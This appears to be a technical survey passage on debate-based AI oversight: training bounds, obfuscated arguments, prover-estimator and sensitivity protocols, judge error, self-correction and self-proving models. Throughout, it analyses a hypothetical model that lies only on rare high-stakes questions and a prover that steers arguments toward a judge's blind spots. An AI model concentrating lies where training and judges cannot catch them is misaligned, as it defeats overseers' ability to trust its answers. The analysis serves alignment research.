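For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest applying online training methods to candidate actions before the system takes any of them, and generating many candidates to reduce the loss further. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response has much influence. Averaging makes scattered errors rare. If a model gives a wrong answer 1% of the time at random, the majority of five independent answers is wrong about once in 100,000 questions. But averaging doesn't remove errors concentrated on particular questions, because a model that always lies about password code will lie in all five answers.

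A more direct remedy is for the developer to multiply the reward on each question by a weight proportional to the harm a lie would do, scaled so that the weights average 1. In the earlier table, lying about all the password code would then lower the average weighted reward by about 0.4 instead of 0.0001. If the shortfall on this new scale is still 0.01, the adversary's policy can do at most 248,500 units of harm, a sixth of what it did before.

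Weighting by stakes cancels them out of the adversary's ratio, so the worst policy is now dishonest wherever the reward gap is smallest. In the example, it uses its whole budget to lie on about half of the hard research claims and stays honest on the password code. Only a better judge or better rules can widen the gap on the research claims.

Sampling grave questions more often has the same effect on the average as weighting them, but the practical problems differ. With weighting, a batch of 1,000 debates has less than a 10% chance of including a question about password code. When one does appear, it counts for more than the rest of the batch combined, which makes training noisy. With heavier sampling, about 40% of debates would use the same 100 questions, each appearing about 4,000 times per million debates. A model could memorise those answers without becoming honest about new password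 code, so the developer would need a large supply of fresh grave questions.

Both remedies require the developer to know which questions are high-stakes. If 10 of the 100 password questions are mistaken for routine ones, weighting weakens the incentive to answer those 10 honestly. Lying on all of them would lower the average reward by about 0.000004 with weights, compared with 0.00001 without, because the questions labelled high-stakes now account for more of the total.

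Larger rewards can also make a bad judge's errors more harmful. If the judge sided with the liar in 55% of debates about research claims, the gap on those questions would be $-0.1$, and weighting would multiply the advantage of lying by about 20. Later work on turning average guarantees into per-question ones uses reweighting more systematically, but it also works only if honesty earns more than lying on the questions it emphasises.

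## Bounds proved for debate protocols

The $2\alpha/\Delta$ bound limits lying in a debate only if a lie loses the prover some reward, which requires a critic that can find the flaw in a false argument. Once the critic has found a flaw, judging it takes little effort. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which the prover writes down the value of every gate in a logic circuit, and the critic names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate the critic means and 3 more for the values of the gate and its two inputs. The players in this analysis have unlimited computing power, whereas a trained critic may know that an argument contains a mistake and still be unable to find it.

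### Flaws that neither player can find

Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. A dishonest prover splits an easy question into sub-claims so that at least one must be false but neither player can tell which.

The standard example is a number, say with 600 digits, that is the product of two large primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The prover claims that it is prime. One of the factors must be no larger than the square root, so the prover divides the candidates up to that point into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The critic knows that one of these ten claims is false, but not which one. It challenges a range, the prover divides that range into ten smaller ones, and after about 300 rounds they reach a single number. A critic that guesses at every step reaches the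 true factor with a probability of about 1 in $10^{300}$. In nearly every debate, the judge therefore checks a true statement, that some number is not a factor, and the prover wins.

The reward gap against this critic is practically zero, although both players know the right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also emerged without prompting in Barnes's experiments, which they take as a sign that training could converge to them in some settings.

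### Writing out every step

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the prover write out its complete argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the prover writes out every step of its reasoning, the critic points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the prover drafts a contract, for example, human raters see only a few sentences, however long the contract is. The critic can find a mistake by working through the same steps, because they are all written out.

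An honest player needs time of order $T\log T$ on a problem that takes $T$ steps to solve. The guarantee holds on every question, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When the judge's answers are fixed and correct, the honest side always wins, so $\Delta=1$. If both players are also within $\alpha$ of their best replies, lying can occur on at most a fraction $2\alpha$ of questions.

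People often disagree about a single step, such as whether a study has a serious flaw, so the protocol has the prover state the probability that a random person would say yes. If the critic disputes the figure, the judge asks many people and compares their answers with it. The judge then accepts true claims with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5, so $\Delta$ is at least 0.2. At $\alpha=0.01$, the limit on lying is 10%.

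The number of people to ask grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how much the final answer changes when individual judgements become slightly more or less likely. $K$ is small for a question about a population's average opinion, but very large for whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, because one changed answer reverses that result. With the constants in the published protocol, even $K=1$ requires about 20 million samples for a disputed step. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, so a practical version might need far fewer.

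The drawback of this protocol is the length of the argument. The protocol covers problems whose full solution people could check step by step, given enough time. For a software change, the prover would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This loses the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that the players expand only the part of the argument they dispute.

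### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to keep the recursion without requiring the critic to locate the flaw. The critic, called the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic states a probability that the true answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no at random with that probability, and pays the prover a small initial reward if the draw matches its answer.
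2. The prover states whether the critic's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The critic assigns probabilities to the sub-claims. It may treat them as linked, for instance by holding that exactly one is false. The protocol draws an answer to each sub-claim at random from these probabilities, and an agreed rule, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true", turns the answers into a verdict on the claim.
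4. If the verdict differs from the critic's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses the difference. A prover that said "about right" neither gains nor loses.
5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 on it, starting from the critic's probability for it.
6. At the last level, the judge answers the remaining sub-claim directly, and this answer replaces the random verdict.

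If the critic gives a claim a probability of 20%, but its probabilities for the sub-claims imply 90%, a prover that said "too low" gains on average 0.7 times the weight of that round. In the version published in 2025, the weight grows by a factor of $8/\epsilon$ from each round to the next, where $\epsilon$ is an error tolerance chosen by the designer. For $\epsilon=0.01$, each round counts 800 times as much as the one before.

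Later rounds carry more weight to protect an honest prover from a critic that denies a true claim. The honest prover always pursues the sub-claim that the critic has estimated worst. The critic must either contradict its earlier estimate or maintain the denial until it reaches the judge, who will reject it. If the critic contradicts itself, the prover gains more in that round than it could have lost in all the earlier ones.

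A dishonest prover can no longer gain an advantage by splitting the possible factors into ten ranges. The critic gives "the number is prime" a probability near 0 and gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, while holding that exactly one range contains a factor. These estimates are consistent because a factor in any range means the number isn't prime. Whichever range the prover pursues, the critic's estimate is typically off by about 0.1. The error is about 0.01 in the next round and keeps shrinking tenfold each round until the judge checks a single number.

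Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a critic built from the prover's own abilities can do something similar against any prover. The construction starts with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. It then searches for a small computation that uses the prover and can tell these probabilities from the truth by more than a margin $\delta$ on average. If it finds one, it moves the probabilities towards the truth and searches again. Standard results for online gradient descent limit the number of corrections to a multiple of $2^q/\delta^2$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in each split. The critic needs on the order of $q\,2^{2q}n/\delta^2$ operations for questions of $n$ bits, and many of these are calls to the prover. The factor $2^{2q}$ is about a million for ten sub-claims and about a trillion for twenty, so each split must stay small.

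Nobody could run this construction, because every correction uses the true answers. It proves that a good critic of limited size exists, but not that training would find it. The critic also depends on the prover it faces, so the theorem concerns Stackelberg equilibria in which the prover moves first. The margin $\delta$ is an average over the training distribution, so it can be small even if the critic does badly on rare questions. If 100 questions in a million concern password code, badly wrong estimates on all of them add at most about 0.0001 to any such average.

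### Stability

The critic's answer to the ten ranges would also work against an honest prover. Suppose a true claim depends on 1,000 true sub-claims, and the critic insists that exactly one is false without knowing which. Each sub-claim's probability is then off by only 0.001, but the verdict is wrong every time. The honest prover has no large error to point to, so its position looks the same as that of a dishonest prover with one well-hidden flaw.

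The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of sub-claims cannot greatly change the conclusion. An argument that relies on a majority of many pieces of evidence can be stable. If 66 of 99 studies support a claim, a critic has to cast doubt on at least 17 of them to overturn it, and so has to be substantially wrong about at least one.

An honest prover needs stability to win, but an honest critic can defeat a false argument without it. If every efficient way of splitting up a true claim is unstable, the prover loses despite being right, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. The prover needs only one stable decomposition, and they expect training to steer it towards a stable one because unstable ones lose on average.

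### The guarantee at near-optimal play

Under the 2025 version of Theorem 6.2, the prover answers more than a fraction $1-4\epsilon$ of questions correctly in any $\alpha$-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with $\alpha<\epsilon/(2n)$. The theorem assumes that some available prover knows the answers to the question and all its sub-claims, and that the argument is stable. Each assumption may fail on at most a fraction $\epsilon/(4n)$ of questions, which is 2.5 per million for $\epsilon=0.01$ and $n=1{,}000$.

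The end of the proof uses one fact about honest provers and one about dishonest ones. An honest prover can earn an average of more than

$$\frac{1-\epsilon}{n}-\frac{\epsilon}{2n}$$

whatever the critic does. If a prover has a dishonesty rate of $\gamma$, some critic can hold its average to

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{n}+\frac{\epsilon}{n}.$$

As in the derivation of the $2\alpha/\Delta$ bound, the trained prover earns at most $\alpha$ more than the second figure and at most $\alpha$ less than the first. Therefore

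$$\alpha\;>\;\frac{1-\epsilon}{n}-\frac{\epsilon}{2n}-\frac{1-\gamma}{n}-\frac{\epsilon}{n}-\alpha,$$

and rearranging gives

$$\gamma\;<\;2.5\,\epsilon+2\alpha n.$$

This is the $2\alpha/\Delta$ bound with $\Delta=1/n$, plus $2.5\epsilon$ for imperfect estimates and exceptional questions. When $\alpha<\epsilon/(2n)$, the term $2\alpha/\Delta$ is below $\epsilon$, so the total is below $3.5\epsilon$. The theorem's bound is this total rounded up.

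For 1,000-bit questions and $\epsilon=0.01$, the shortfall has to be under 0.000005, and the prover is then right on more than 96% of questions. If training reaches a shortfall of 0.001, the term $2\alpha n$ equals 2, so the upper bound on the dishonesty rate is just over 200% and gives no guarantee.

Rewards in the final round run from $-1$ to 1, but an honest answer earns only about $1/n$, or 0.001 when $n = 1000$. A prover that lied about everything would earn about 0 against the critic in the proof. A shortfall of 0.001 is therefore as large as the whole difference in reward between complete honesty and constant lying.

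These figures illustrate the formula but don't describe a debate that anyone would run. The theorem sets the number of levels at $\log n/\log(8/\epsilon)-1$, which is almost zero for $n=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. At the same $\epsilon$, one full level of sub-claims would need 640,000-bit questions, and the shortfall would then have to be below about 0.000000008.

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the theorem because the 2025 version had defined stability wrongly. The old definition used the probability of each sub-claim given the answers already drawn, and the new one uses its overall probability. The difference matters when the critic treats sub-claims as linked. Suppose 99 sub-claims are all true, and the critic assigns a 10% chance to all of them being false together. The critic's overall probability for each sub-claim is then off by 0.1, and so is the verdict. The 2025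 theorem relied on arguments that at least halved the critic's errors at each level, and no argument can do that against such a critic.

In the corrected theorem, errors may grow by a factor of up to $\rho$ at each of $d$ levels, and an honest answer earns about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ instead of $1/n$. A shortfall below $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ guarantees that the prover is right on more than a fraction $1-5\epsilon$ of questions. For $\rho=4$ and $d=4$, the reward is about 1/1,024, so the earlier cases barely change. With $\epsilon=0.01$, a shortfall below about 0.00001 guarantees right answers on more than 95% of questions. If the end of the proof follows the same steps as before, a shortfall of 0.001 again leaves no guarantee. This reward gap is still far larger than in an ordinary recursive debate with a guessing critic, who would find a single flaw about once in 96 million debates if there were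 99 sub-claims at each of four levels.

### Sampling sub-claims by sensitivity

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. They noticed that stability is equivalent to having a limit on fractional block sensitivity, $\rho$, which measures how easily a few false sub-claims can flip a conclusion.

One example is a social-science paper whose statistical assumption counts as justified if most published studies in the field are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 studies, and the prover claims that 66 are sound and support the assumption. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at most 49 meet that standard, so at least 17 of the prover's 66 claims are false. A critic that doesn't know which claims are false can pick one at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a false one. If the prover had claimed only 50 studies, the critic's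 chance could be as low as 1 in 50, because a single false claim would be enough to overturn the majority.

In the general definition, each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and every group of sub-claims whose reversal would flip the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity $\rho$ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under this condition. With 66 supporting studies, any 17 of them form such a group, so each gets a weight of $1/17$ and $\rho=66/17\approx3.9$. With 50 supporting studies, $\rho=50$. If a claim needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true, $\rho=10$.

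The critic also uses these weights to sample, picking each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the prover's main claim is false, the sub-claims the prover got wrong must form one of the groups in the definition, because correcting them changes the conclusion to the true one. Together they have a weight of at least 1 out of a total of $\rho$, so the critic picks a wrong one with probability at least $1/\rho$.

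In the full protocol, the prover splits its claim, answers each sub-claim, and loses at once if its answers don't imply the claim. It also loses if the sensitivity of the split exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$. Otherwise the critic samples a sub-claim, and the prover has to defend its answer to that one in the same way. After $d$ levels, the judge answers the remaining sub-claim, and the prover wins if the judge agrees with it. A false claim leads to a false sub-claim with a probability of at least $1/\rho$ at each level, whatever the prover does, so

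$$\Pr[\text{the prover loses}]\;\ge\;\rho^{-d}\quad\text{for every false answer}.$$

The prover in the prime-number example would lose at the first step if the limit were 4, because its claim that none of ten ranges contains a factor has a sensitivity of 10. If the limit were 10, the prover could continue, but the guaranteed chance of catching it over 300 levels would be $10^{-300}$, the same as by guessing. The protocol rules out arguments in which a single flaw would be decisive and hard to find, but it doesn't locate hidden flaws any better than before.

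Arguments built from many independent supports benefit most. An argument with five levels, in which each claim rests on 99 sub-claims, has about 9.5 billion final sub-claims, but with $\rho=4$ the critic needs only on the order of 1,000 samples to find a false one. A chain of reasoning in which every step must hold does not benefit. Repeatedly halving a chain of 1,024 steps gives $\rho=2$ and ten levels, so the catch probability is $2^{-10}$, the same as for checking one step at random.

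Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both players. An honest prover with a low-sensitivity argument wins every run against any critic, so it cannot do better by lying. An honest critic uses the same sampling rule against every prover, whereas the critic in prover-estimator debate has to fit its estimates to the prover it faces. For the critic, the term "dominant" is only loosely accurate in a single run, because a critic that happened to know which sub-claim was false would do better than one that samples. The term is accurate once the players repeat the debate on the order of $\rho^d\log n$ times, because the sampling critic then almost certainly catches any false answer.

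They also prove that no protocol can do much better without knowing more about the judge. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, the final sub-claims are all different questions, and a checker can learn about human judgement only by asking for individual judgements. For any checker that asks for $m$ judgements, another possible set of human judgements reverses the conclusion, and the checker can tell the two sets apart with an advantage of at most $m\rho^{-d}$. To be right with probability $1-e$ under both sets, it needs at least $(1-2e)\rho^d$ judgements, which is about 1,000 for 99% accuracy with $\rho=4$ and $d=5$.

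The limit counts both the judgements the critic predicts and those it requests from people. Doubly-efficient debate needs only a constant number of human judgements, but its critic may have to work through the entire argument. The table compares the three protocols.

| Protocol | Problems it covers | Equilibrium | Guarantee covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Those with a full written argument that people could check | Honest play beats any opponent | Every question | About $T\log T$ steps for an honest player; a constant number of human judgements, or about $K^2$ if judgements vary |
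| Prover-estimator debate | Those with a stable decomposition whose sub-claims the prover can answer | Stackelberg, with the prover moving first | The average over a distribution | A critic whose size grows as $2^{2q}$ with the number of sub-claims; one human verdict per debate |
| Sensitivity protocol | The same as prover-estimator debate | Dominant strategies | Every question | About $\rho^d\log n$ runs, each with one human verdict |

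### A sound protocol and a dishonest policy

The protocol catches each false answer with probability $\rho^{-d}$, however rare the question. This property is called per-question soundness. A policy trained with the protocol can still be dishonest on some questions, because training optimizes an average over questions.

For $\rho=4$ and $d=5$, the critic is sure to catch a false answer in only one run out of 1,024. If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and training plays one run per question, the reward gap can therefore be as small as 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The sampling rule needs no trained critic, because a program can compute the weights from the agreed rule and draw the sub-claims. The bound for a fixed critic therefore applies, and $\gamma\le1{,}024\,\alpha$. At a shortfall of 0.001, this bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't limit how often the prover lies. At a shortfall of 0.0001, it still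 allows the prover to lie on about a tenth of all questions.

The table shows how quickly this worsens as arguments become deeper or more sensitive. The last column gives the largest shortfall that limits lying to 1% of questions if each question gets a single run.

| Sensitivity ($\rho$) | Levels ($d$) | Chance of catching a lie per run | Runs needed to catch 99% of lies | Shortfall needed with single runs |
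|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 in 32 | 146 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 in 64 | 293 | 0.00016 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 4,714 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | about 460,000 | 0.0000001 |

Repeated runs widen the gap if the prover has to win all of them. A lying prover wins all $m$ runs with probability at most $(1-1/1{,}024)^m$, which drops to 1% at about 4,700 runs. An honest prover still wins every time, so the gap rises to 0.99, and a shortfall of 0.001 limits lying to about 0.1% of questions. Rewarding the prover for its average score over the 4,700 runs would not widen the gap because, as with averaging eight votes, the expected reward for a lie stays the same. Requiring a win in every run would take 4.7 billion verdicts for a million training questions.

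Rare lies also survive this, because a prover that always lies about the 100 password questions in a million loses less than 0.0001 of average reward even under the strict rule, and about 0.0000001 with single runs.

Per-question soundness is more useful when a developer runs the protocol on an answer before acting on it. If the trained model outputs a false claim that a change to the password code is safe, running the protocol 4,700 times on that claim catches the error with 99% probability, no matter how rarely the question came up in training. The doubly-efficient design also runs a debate when the model is in use, but without human judges. Users accept the prover's output unless the critic points out a flaw, so the check depends on the quality of the trained critic and fails if the critic has learned never to object.

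### When the judge makes mistakes

Li and colleagues assume that the judge never errs, and the rule that one loss proves a lie depends heavily on this. If the judge gives the wrong verdict in 0.1% of runs, independently each time, an honest prover expects about 4.7 losses over 4,714 runs and fails the test more than 99% of the time. The liar almost always fails too, so the reward gap between them falls from 0.99 to about 0.009. At a shortfall of 0.001, the limit on lying goes back up from 0.1% to about 11%.

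A developer can recover most of this gap by counting losses over many runs. In a single run, an honest prover loses 0.1% of the time, and a liar loses about 0.197% of the time if the critic catches it as rarely as the theorem allows. Over 4,714 runs, the liar loses about 9.3 times on average. If the prover fails only when it loses at least 7 runs, an honest prover passes about 80% of the time and the liar about 18%. The gap in pass probability is then about 0.62, so a prover with a shortfall of 0.001 can lie at most roughly 0.16% of the time.

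A test that fails one honest answer in five may be good enough for training, where false alarms mostly add noise, but it is too crude for checking a single important answer. To fail fewer than 1% of honest answers and pass fewer than 1% of dishonest ones, the developer needs about 34,000 runs and a threshold of 49 losses. An honest prover then loses 34 runs on average, and a dishonest one about 67. If the judge errs in 1% of runs instead of 0.1%, the developer needs about 250,000 runs.

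Setting the threshold also requires an accurate estimate of the judge's error rate. If the developer believes the rate is 0.1% but it is 0.2%, an honest prover loses 68 of 34,000 runs on average and nearly always fails. Estimating a rate that small takes many questions with known answers, of the same kind the judge faces at the end of real debates.

Repeated runs can correct a judge's independent errors but not its systematic ones, which recur just as they do in repeated votes on one debate. The critic chooses which sub-claims to follow, but the prover chooses how to split the argument and which sub-claims to answer falsely. If the judge always accepts a certain kind of plausible but false statement about, say, a cryptographic library, the prover can build its false argument so that every wrong branch ends in a statement of that kind. The critic will still reach a false sub-claim at least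 once in 1,024 runs, but the judge will side with the prover each time.

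## From honest on average to honest on every question

A policy that lies only about password code can still be very honest on average. Computer scientists have long studied a similar problem, in which a program is wrong on a small share of inputs and someone needs the right output for a particular one. A worst-case to average-case reduction turns such a program into one that is right, with high probability, on every input. If developers could do this with a trained prover, average-case honesty would be enough. They could also repeatedly retrain a policy on the questions it gets wrong, or require a proof of each answer before anyone acts on it.

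### Hiding the question from the solver

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, use a faulty program to correct its own errors. The simplest case is a linear function, for which $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$. To find $f(x)$, draw a random $r$, ask the program for $f(x+r)$ and $f(r)$, and subtract:

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r).$$

Suppose a solver computes $f(x)=7x$, with arithmetic that wraps around at 101, and is right on all 101 possible inputs except 5. Asking for $f(5)$ directly always gives a wrong answer. If $r=60$, the two queries are instead 65 and 60, the solver correctly returns 51 and 16, and the difference is 35, which is $7\times5$. The method fails only if one of the two queries is 5, which happens when $r$ is 0 or 5, a chance of 2 in 101, or about 2%.

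The same bound holds for any input. Since $r$ is uniformly random, so is $x+r$, whatever $x$ is. If the solver is wrong on 1% of inputs, each query therefore has a 1% chance of hitting one of them, and the subtraction is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating the procedure 15 times with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result fails only if at least 8 tries go wrong, which has a probability of at most

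$$\sum_{j=8}^{15}\binom{15}{j}(0.02)^j(0.98)^{15-j}\approx1.5\times10^{-10}.$$

That is below one in a billion, for 30 calls to the solver.

Each query on its own is a random number that reveals nothing about $x$. The solver therefore cannot tell which question someone wants answered, so it cannot save its errors for the most important ones. The two queries must go to separate copies of the solver that cannot communicate, because a single copy that saw both could subtract them, recover $x$ and falsify one of its answers.

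The developer also has to know that the solver is wrong on only 1% of inputs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how to check this almost without an answer key. One test draws two random inputs and checks whether the solver's output on their sum equals the sum of its outputs on each. A program that always returns 0 would pass, so a second test compares the outputs for a random $z$ and for $z+1$, which in the example must differ by 7. For multiplication with wrap-around arithmetic, the published version needs about 6,900 rounds of the first test to keep the risk of a wrong verdict below 1%. It passes programs that are wrong on less than about 0.12% of inputs and fails those wrong on more than 6.25%. Programs in between may pass or fail.

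### Polynomials, and solvers that are mostly wrong

Richard Lipton extended the idea in 1991 to the permanent, which is computed from a square matrix in the same way as the determinant but without the minus signs. For a $2\times2$ matrix with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, it is $ad+bc$. For large matrices, computing it is as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula, the problem in Azar and Micali's rational proof.

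To find the permanent of an $n\times n$ matrix $X$, draw a random matrix $R$ and ask for the permanents of $X+R$, $X+2R$ and so on up to $X+(n+1)R$. The permanent of $X+tR$ is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n$, so $n+1$ values determine it, and its value at $t=0$ is the permanent of $X$. Let $X$ have rows $(1,2)$ and $(3,4)$, and let $R$ have rows $(5,1)$ and $(0,2)$. The three queries have permanents 45, 100 and 175. For a polynomial of degree 2, the value at 0 is three times the first minus three times the second plus the third:

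$$3\times45-3\times100+175=10,$$

which is indeed $1\times4+2\times3$. With arithmetic that wraps around at a large enough prime number, each query on its own is a uniformly random matrix.

Larger matrices need a more accurate solver. A $10\times10$ matrix takes 11 queries, so a solver that is wrong on 1% of matrices gives a wrong result at most 11% of the time, and a majority vote can repair that. A $100\times100$ matrix takes 101 queries, so the bound for the same solver is above 100%. Lowering the bound to a third requires a solver that is wrong on at most about 0.3% of matrices. *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991) extended the approach to polynomials more generally.

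Voting fails when the solver is wrong most of the time. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (Asadi, Golovnev and colleagues, 2022) shows how to correct solvers that succeed on 1% of inputs or fewer. Its main example is multiplying two matrices, for which the earlier reduction needed a solver that was right three-quarters of the time. Roughly, the paper proves that any input is a sum of four inputs from the small part that the solver handles, plus a simple correction, and that an algorithm can find such a split. When the matrix entries come from a large enough range, the corrected solver's running time grows with the fourth power of the inverse success rate, which at 1% is a factor of 100 million before counting constants.

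The same work shows that this cannot always succeed. Many solvers first store an input and then answer queries about it, and their errors may depend on the input, the query or both. Asadi and colleagues prove that some linear problems have no general method of correction if the solver is right only on average over inputs and queries together. For example, if a solver that looks up entries in a list always gives the wrong value for entry 7, the other entries contain no information about the correct value.

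### Why ordinary questions do not self-correct

These problems share a property called random self-reducibility, which means the answer to any question $x$ is easy to compute from the answers to a few random questions, each drawn from a distribution that does not depend on $x$. Asadi and colleagues list other examples from cryptography, including the discrete logarithm problem and RSA.

The question "is this change to the password code safe?" has no known counterpart to $x+r$. A developer could paraphrase it, but a prover that lies about password code would lie about the paraphrase too. Splitting it into sub-questions about individual functions also leaves the topic recognisable. Mixing in unrelated questions doesn't hide it either, because their answers don't help to answer the original one. UK AISI's suggestion of averaging over many outputs keeps the vote but doesn't disguise the question.

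There is evidence that no disguise exists for some formally defined problems. NP-complete problems are the hardest ones in NP, such as deciding whether a logical formula has any satisfying assignment. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* (1993), proved that if an NP-complete problem had a reduction that prepares all its random queries before seeing any answers, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. Level $k$ of this hierarchy roughly corresponds to asking whether the first player can win a game of $k$ moves. The collapse would mean that every game with a fixed number of moves reduces to one with three, which most complexity theorists think is false.

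The proof would let a prover show that a formula has no solution. Suppose the reduction turned any formula into ten random-looking ones, and that 30% of such random formulas were satisfiable. The prover runs the reduction 10,000 times and supplies a satisfying assignment for every query that has one. It cannot fake an assignment, and if it concealed many of them, the total would fall noticeably below 30%. Most runs must therefore contain only true answers, and the judge can use them to work out whether the original formula has a solution. Short proofs of this kind for every unsatisfiable formula would make the hierarchy collapse.

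*On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) extended the barrier to reductions whose random queries are about a different problem in NP. Neither result rules out reductions that use earlier answers to choose later queries. The permanent is probably harder than any problem in NP and still self-corrects, so difficulty alone is not the obstacle. It self-corrects because of its algebraic structure, which questions that depend on human judgement have not been shown to have.

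### Reweighting the questions a policy gets wrong

A developer who cannot disguise questions can still change how often each one comes up in training. Imagine a game in which an adversary picks a question and the developer picks a policy, and the adversary scores the probability $\ell_\pi(x)$ that policy $\pi$ answers question $x$ dishonestly. Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies because both have a finite, if enormous, number of options:

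$$\max_{D}\,\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell_\pi(x)\big]\;=\;\min_{Q}\,\max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim Q}\big[\ell_\pi(x)\big].$$

On the left, the adversary commits to a distribution $D$ of questions, and the developer replies with the best policy for it. On the right, the developer commits to a random mixture $Q$ of policies, and the adversary replies with the worst question. So if training can reach a dishonesty rate of 4% on every distribution, some mixture of policies is dishonest at most 4% of the time on every question. By the $2\alpha/\Delta$ bound, a shortfall of 0.01 and a reward gap of 0.5 would be enough for the 4% rate, provided they held for every distribution and not just for $\mu$.

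Suppose there are three kinds of yes-or-no question, about passwords, databases and networks, and three policies, each of which always lies about a different kind and is honest about the other two. In any distribution of questions, at least one kind makes up a third or less, so the policy that lies about that kind lies at most a third of the time. Choosing a policy at random for each question gives a one-third chance of a lie on every kind. A majority vote among all three is always right, because two of them are honest on any question.

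Boosting is a practical way to find such a committee. In AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire developed in the 1990s, the developer trains a policy, finds the questions it gets wrong, raises their weight and trains another policy on the new distribution. The new weights give the previous policy's errors exactly half of the total. If the first policy is wrong only on 100 password questions in a million, their share of the distribution rises from 0.01% to 50%. Under a perfect judge, a second policy that always lied about them would lose half of the available reward instead of 0.01%. If every round produces a policy with a 4% error rate on its own distribution, a weighted vote of 15 policies is right on all million questions.

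Unlike weighting by stakes, this procedure works even if the developer does not know in advance which questions are high-stakes. But the judge must recognise every wrong answer, because questions do not gain weight from errors the judge misses. In the example, about 1% of the questions were hard research claims. If the judge accepts false answers to them, their share falls to 0.5% once the password questions take up half of the distribution, so they influence training even less than before. If the judge instead rejects some honest answers, those questions gain weight in each round until a policy learns to give the false answers that the judge accepts.

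The premise that training succeeds on every distribution is also strong, since one such distribution contains only the hardest question. The premise is false, and the theorem gives no guarantee, if no available policy answers that question correctly, if the judge rewards a lie about it, or if the model avoids exploring honest strategies on some topic.

Boosting corrects only the questions in its training set. If a model lies about one question in a million, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing such a question, and otherwise boosting has nothing to reweight. For questions outside the sample, the developer has to rely on the policies generalising. Running a committee also takes a lot of compute. Training a single model to imitate the committee's vote would reduce that, but it means training on an average loss again, so a rare error could return.

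*Verify to Amplify* (2026) replaces the committee's vote with a learned judge that accepts or rejects each step of a long answer. It assumes that after any correct partial solution, at least one of several weak models is good enough to continue it, and proves that checking each step amplifies the models' success exponentially. A model that gets each step right half the time solves a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. With ten tries per step and a judge that always recognises a correct step, it succeeds about 98% of the time. As with boosting, the gain depends on the judge being right.

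### Requiring a proof with each answer

A developer can refuse to use any answer that lacks a proof, instead of making the policy honest on every question. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model self-proving if it gives an answer and then convinces a judge that the answer is correct. The judge is a short, hand-written program that may question the model over several rounds. It must accept correct answers from a perfectly honest prover. It must also have per-question soundness, meaning that on any question it accepts a wrong answer with at most a small probability, however powerful the prover.

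Amit and colleagues trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and prove its answer. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53, and the proof consists of two multipliers, 1 and $-1$, such that $212\times1-159\times1=53$. The judge checks that 53 divides both numbers, so it is a common divisor. It also checks the equation, which implies that any other common divisor must divide 53 and so cannot be larger. No false answer can pass both checks. According to Paper Notes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a third-party summary, the best version of the trained model proved its answer 96% of the time.

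That 96% is an average over the test distribution, whereas soundness holds on every question. Suppose a judge in some other task accepts a wrong answer to any given question with probability at most 1%, and a model passes 96% of the time. Then at least 95% of the model's answers are correct on average.

A prover that always lies about password code would be just as dishonest under this scheme, but its lies would fail the check. The training shortfall now results in answers without valid proofs. These could still occur on the questions that matter most, leaving the developer with no answer where it needs one. Amit and colleagues suggest asking the model again or finding a better model.

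They propose two ways to train such models. In one, the model learns to imitate transcripts of conversations that the judge accepted. In the other, the model generates its own conversations and learns only from the accepted ones. The second method works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, so they suggest starting with imitation. They prove that imitation reaches nearly the best possible success rate, but the proof assumes convexity, as the low-stakes bound does.

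In principle, this approach covers every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, because they all have interactive proofs. It doesn't cover questions for which nobody can define a correct answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs*, a 2024 paper on training provers and judges together, points out that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted judges.

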